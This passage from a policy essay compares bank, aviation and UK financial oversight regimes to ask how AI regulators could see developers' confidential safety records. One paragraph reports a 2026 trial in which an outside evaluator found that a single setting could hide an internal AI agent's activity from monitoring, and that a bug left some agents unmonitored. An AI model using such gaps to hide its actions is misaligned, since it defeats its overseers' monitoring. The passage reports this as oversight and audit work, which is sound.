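The federal provision's wording might already help some AI developers in New York, because the department that houses the state's new AI office also supervises banks. The provision protects "any person", so a developer could argue that it covers submissions to the department. But a court might well decide that Congress had only banking in mind.

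Other rules limit where bank records can go next:

- Banking agencies can share privileged information with other parts of the federal government without waiving the privilege, according to Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief*.
- The U.S. Code requires the Attorney General and the FTC to keep confidential the bank data they receive for merger reviews.
- An examiner who reveals borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans without authority commits a federal crime under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 1906*.
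- Agencies can invoke a bank examination privilege, which lets them resist litigants' demands for their opinions about a bank, though a judge can override it. State rules vary, and *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* cites a Delaware statute that bars litigants from obtaining confidential supervisory information at all.

These rules protect a bank mainly from outsiders, so the regulator can still fine the bank or remove an executive because of what its examiners found. Privileged documents are a partial exception. According to Mondaq, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is not entitled to discovery of privileged material under its rules for formal enforcement cases. An examiner might therefore read a lawyer's memo that the OCC's enforcement staff could not demand.

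Access does not guarantee that a regulator will act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Because the findings were confidential, depositors and investors could not press the bank to act on them, although publishing them might have caused a run sooner.

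### Aviation reports and honest mistakes

US aviation goes further than banking by limiting punishment. Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude because she misread an instrument. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program, she can report the mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, her union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). She usually has to report it promptly, often within 24 hours.

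The committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what should happen next, such as retraining the pilot or changing a checklist. If it accepts the report, the FAA does not fine her or suspend her licence. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, deliberate falsehoods or intentional disregard for safety.

Flight data has a similar protection. Many airlines record how their aircraft fly and look for patterns, such as unstable landings at a particular airport. An airline with an approved programme gives the FAA combined data that does not identify individual pilots. FAA regulations bar the agency from using this data in enforcement against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". A separate statute lets the FAA withhold safety information from the public if companies provided it voluntarily and disclosure would discourage them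 from providing more.

Airlines can also report their own violations. The FAA normally doesn't fine an airline for an inadvertent violation if the airline stops it immediately and adopts a lasting fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but the airline flew the planes 1,451 more times before it completed the inspections. It found cracks in six of the planes.

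Two FAA inspectors complained, and Congress held hearings in 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised an overly collaborative relationship between the FAA's local office and Southwest, which eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The rule was sensible, but one friendly official had been able to apply it to an airline that did not meet its conditions.

These programmes do not protect reports from everyone. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006 and killed 49 people, victims' families asked the airline for its employees' safety reports. A federal judge refused to treat the reports as privileged, because the limits on the FAA did not bind private litigants. Employees also fear discipline from their own managers, and in 2008 American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed during a dispute with the pilots' union over protection from such discipline.

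At an AI developer, too, a rule that only restrained the regulator would not protect an engineer from her own manager.

### Skilled persons in British finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a financial firm to pay for a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The FCA sets the report's scope and can approve the firm's choice of expert or appoint one itself. The expert examines the firm's records, interviews staff and reports to the FCA.

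The contract must let the expert speak to the FCA directly and require the expert to report certain serious concerns. A firm therefore cannot rely on an ordinary duty of confidentiality to keep unwelcome findings from the regulator. This differs greatly from the audits in Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor and can redact the report it sends to the state.

Rule SUP 5.6 in the FCA's handbook explains how the underlying statute applies to confidentiality and privilege. The FCA cannot force a firm to disclose legally privileged communications, so the red-team memo's request for legal advice would stay private. The expert and the FCA need consent to pass on confidential information unless the law provides an exception, such as for criminal proceedings. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime. But the FCA may use the report to discipline the firm.

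Confidentiality helped keep struggling small businesses waiting years for a detailed account of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned experts to investigate, and their 2016 report found that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. The FCA published only a summary, partly because it needed consent to release confidential material. A parliamentary committee published the full report in February 2018, after a leak. That July, the FCA announced that it could not discipline the bank, because most of the relevant lending was unregulated.

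A skilled person's report can give a regulator expertise it lacks, but it cannot expand the regulator's legal powers. An AI law would have to decide when people harmed by a developer may learn what the skilled person found.

| | US bank supervision | US aviation reporting | UK skilled persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Internal files, minutes, interviews and sometimes legal advice | Employees' reports, flight data and airlines' own disclosures | Whatever the expert needs, except privileged material |
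| Who sees it | Examiners and some other agencies | The FAA, the airline and often the union | The expert and the FCA |
| What the limits prevent | Litigants claiming that the bank waived its privilege, and most onward disclosure | Most penalties based on accepted reports, and much public disclosure | Onward disclosure without consent or a legal exception |
| What they still allow | Penalties by the regulator | Penalties for crimes and deliberate acts | Penalties by the regulator |
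| A notable failure | Supervisors did not make Silicon Valley Bank fix known problems | An official protected Southwest while it kept flying uninspected aircraft | Small businesses waited years for the full report on RBS |

### Privilege logs and private inspection by a judge

Even when a regulator has broad access, a developer will sometimes claim that a record is legally privileged. The regulator first checks the privilege log, the developer's list of what it has withheld. Each entry gives the document's date, author, recipients and type, and the reason for the claim, without revealing the legal advice.

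If the privilege log entry for the red-team memo lists four engineers as recipients, the regulator can argue that the memo was mainly a bug report. But a developer can write an entry too vague for anyone to judge the privilege claim, such as "email regarding legal issues". A regulator should be able to demand a better description, and a court can treat a seriously inadequate log as a waiver of privilege.

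If the log does not settle the dispute, a judge can read the memo in camera and order the developer to hand over the description of the dangerous prompt, with the legal question blacked out. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that before a judge inspects a document to decide whether the crime-fraud exception removes its privilege, the party seeking the document must offer enough facts to support a reasonable, good-faith belief that the inspection may reveal evidence of crime or fraud. This prevents investigators from asking judges to search a company's legal files at random.

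In camera review works much better for six records than for thousands. In lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, the drug company Merck claimed privilege for about 30,000 documents, and a federal judge tried to review them all himself. An appeals court suggested sampling, and an outside expert eventually examined about 2,000. An AI regulator would probably need the same approach. If a sample showed that most of a developer's privilege claims were invalid, the judge could order the developer to redo its privilege log at its own expense.

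### Laws that prevent waiver

Some state privacy laws already let an attorney general read a company's sensitive internal assessments without the company losing legal privilege. In Virginia, companies must assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and the attorney general can demand a relevant assessment during an investigation. The assessment stays exempt from public records requests, and handing it over does not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Colorado and Connecticut have similar clauses, and Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, gave similar protections to documents that the attorney general could require from AI developers.

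California's SB 53 has no such clause. Adding one would address a legitimate concern about the red-team memo, though it might not resolve it in every court. A federal rule of evidence generally requires federal courts to respect a state's law on waiver when a company discloses a record in a "state proceeding", but a developer could not be certain that an attorney general's investigation counts as one.

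A non-waiver clause would not protect most of the safety committee's minutes, because it can preserve only a privilege that already exists. To keep the fifth member's argument out of private lawsuits, a legislature would have to write a separate protection and decide whether it was fair to people the model had harmed.

### What the AI proposals would reach

Researchers have proposed several ways to give outsiders more access to AI developers, but some would reveal only what a model can do.

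*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tiers of reporting. Developers would report risks, safeguards, harms and near misses to governments, other participating developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about how developers train and use their models.

A developer would have to share its own safety information to receive other developers', which gives it a reason to take part. It would also describe its review processes, including times when they failed or staff did not follow them. It might report that its chief executive overruled a request for delay, but would not necessarily include the minutes. Officials could then ask for more about the company's design decisions and internal processes.

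The narrowest proposal is structured access, in which a developer gives evaluators controlled ways to examine a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers. At the highest, they can inspect its internal workings, retrain it and read comprehensive technical information about it. No level includes records of how managers decided to release the model.

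Brundage and colleagues go much further with four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide:

- Level 1 takes weeks or a few months and focuses on one system, with limited information about related internal decisions. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says.
- Level 2 takes at least several months and includes records of governance decisions, such as release checklists. The auditor can check whether practice matches policy in the areas examined, but might miss a sophisticated fraud.
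- Level 3 lasts for years and gives the auditor authority to examine any system, process or decision.
- Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and technical checks on hardware, so that auditors could detect deliberate deception.

In the invented case, a level 1 auditor might learn that a committee had approved the release. A level 2 auditor could compare the minutes with the developer's policy and interview the fifth member. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. As of January 2026, they did not consider the two highest levels feasible.

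A developer could also audit itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports to the board, separately from the managers it checks. The team could examine safety committees, release decisions and the power to override safeguards. Internal staff could handle the most sensitive records, while outside specialists saw only what they needed. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of governance to cost less and stay accurate for longer than audits of models, because committees change more slowly than software. But the findings would go to the board, so a regulator would still need legal power to obtain them.

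The most recent proposal, from September, concerns embedded evaluators. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessment by outsiders with access similar to that of the developer's own risk staff. They suggest sharing documents such as deployment decision records and board minutes. However, the minimum scope they recommend is largely technical. It covers how developers monitor and restrict their internal AI agents and whether their models behave as intended. An evaluator with that scope might have no reason to ask for the minutes of a launch meeting.

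In an early trial in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. He found that changing a single software setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitoring system. He also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. The trial shows that an outsider with enough access can find flaws quickly, but one trial at a willing company can't show how other companies would respond.

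| Proposal | Does it reach decision records? | Who receives the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to governments | Descriptions of review processes, and more if officials ask | Governments, with part going to other developers and experts |
| Structured access | No, only models and technical information | Evaluators and the developer |
| Level 1 audit | A limited amount about the audited system | The company, with summaries for outsiders |
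| Level 2 audit | Yes, in the areas examined | The company and sometimes regulators |
| Level 3 or 4 audit | Yes, any decision | The company, and an oversight body that gets unredacted reports |
| Internal audit | Yes, if the audit covers governance | The board |
| Embedded assessment | Yes, if the agreed scope includes them | The developer and the public, with government as a last resort |

Under most of the proposals that give access to decision records, the findings go to someone other than a regulator, while the proposal designed for governments relies mainly on developers' descriptions. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a level 2 audit and having the unredacted report sent to the regulator. The FCA's system shows that this arrangement can work with private experts.

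Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators in embedded assessments should report serious problems first to a senior safety employee, then to the board and, if both fail to act, to a government body. They admit that developers may resist the last step while participation is voluntary. They also warn that board minutes and incident reports could become easier for litigants to obtain once a developer shares them. The contractual remedies they propose, such as notifying the developer of a subpoena, would give it time to object but could not make the records privileged.

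### Theft from the regulator

The strongest evidence for developers' fear of leaks is a breach at a bank regulator, the OCC. The OCC (2025) said it learned of suspicious activity in its email system on 11 February 2025 and disabled the compromised accounts the next day. The breach exposed highly sensitive information about banks' finances. InvestmentNews' *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* reports that hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts for over a year. Banks also regularly gave the OCC reports on their cybersecurity, which attackers would find useful.

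The OCC notified the public of the breach in late February but did not write to banks' chief executives until 14 April. According to S&P Global, many banks learned of the breach only when the press reported it in April. JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information with the agency electronically. Bank of America reportedly paused sharing too, according to Banking Dive, but other banks did not.

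A law against disclosure does little to stop a foreign hacker, so the OCC breach strengthens the case for having officials read the raw test logs and the dangerous prompt at the developer's office, on the developer's computers. They would take away only notes that omit technical details. European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect, with read-only access to the relevant systems.

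Without their technical details, the minutes and the decision note pose less of a security risk. A thief could use them to embarrass the company but not to break into a network. An AI law could require on-site inspection for the logs and ordinary secure transfer for the minutes. It should also require the regulator to tell developers promptly about any breach.

### Too few experts and too much familiarity

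Regulators gain little from seeing safety records they cannot understand. Kolt and colleagues say that an agency receiving developers' reports needs strong security, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and that governments will need significant time to build an agency with all four. Private audits also face a shortage of independent experts. Brundage and colleagues note that many AI experts own shares in the companies they might audit. They suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, but that experts who do own shares could help with narrow technical questions if they disclose their holdings.

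The skilled-person system partly solves the problem, because the regulator can use outside experts at the firm's expense while keeping control of the questions. A state office with a few AI specialists could supervise such a review even if it could not do one itself. The shortage of specialists also matters less for decision records than for models. An experienced bank examiner could probably tell from the minutes that a committee member had asked for a delay and that nobody had answered her argument, even if the examiner needed help judging whether she was right.

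Long contact with a company can make inspectors too sympathetic to it. Charnock and colleagues recommend several precautions for embedded evaluators:

- Evaluators should rotate, so that nobody spends too long with one developer.
- They should wait before taking a job with a company they assessed, as some senior bank examiners must do for a year.
- Colleagues who do not work at the developer should review their findings.

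Rotation has a drawback, since each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. The Southwest case suggests that review by colleagues may matter most. The supervisor had grown too close to the airline, but two other inspectors knew what was happening and reported it. If only one official at an AI regulator can read a developer's minutes, nobody else can notice if that official ignores a warning in them.

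Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that access might also lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. Limits on punishment could reduce this, but probably not among managers who have something serious to hide.

### Serious faults that go unpunished

A rule that stops a regulator from using what it reads can protect people who deserve punishment. A famous American example is Oliver North, a White House aide who helped organise secret arms sales to Iran and support for rebels in Nicaragua. Congress made him testify in 1987 and granted him immunity, so prosecutors could not use his testimony or any evidence derived from it. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were unaffected by his televised testimony. Prosecutors then dropped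 the case.

An AI law with the same rule would cause similar trouble, because a regulator that had read a developer's whole safety file would struggle to prove that any later discovery had a completely independent source. A narrower rule would bar penalties based on the protected report itself but let the regulator follow the leads in it and use other records. This would reassure employees less, but it would stop a company from making itself almost impossible to prosecute by disclosing everything.

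The law would also have to specify who gets the protection. Suppose an engineer at the invented developer reports that she ended two safety tests early by mistake. Under a rule like the FAA's, the regulator would not penalise her and could tell other developers how to avoid the error. The chief executive, however, deliberately approved the launch after a committee member warned him about the flaw. He could argue that he had honestly considered the risk acceptable, and a regulator would have to read the minutes to decide whether he had weighed the warning or disregarded it.

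The Southwest case suggests two further conditions. The protection should end if the company leaves the hazard in place, and more than one official should have to agree that a report qualifies. The regulator should still be able to order a fix. Even if it could not fine the developer for what the engineer had reported, it should be able to make the developer repeat the tests before releasing another model.
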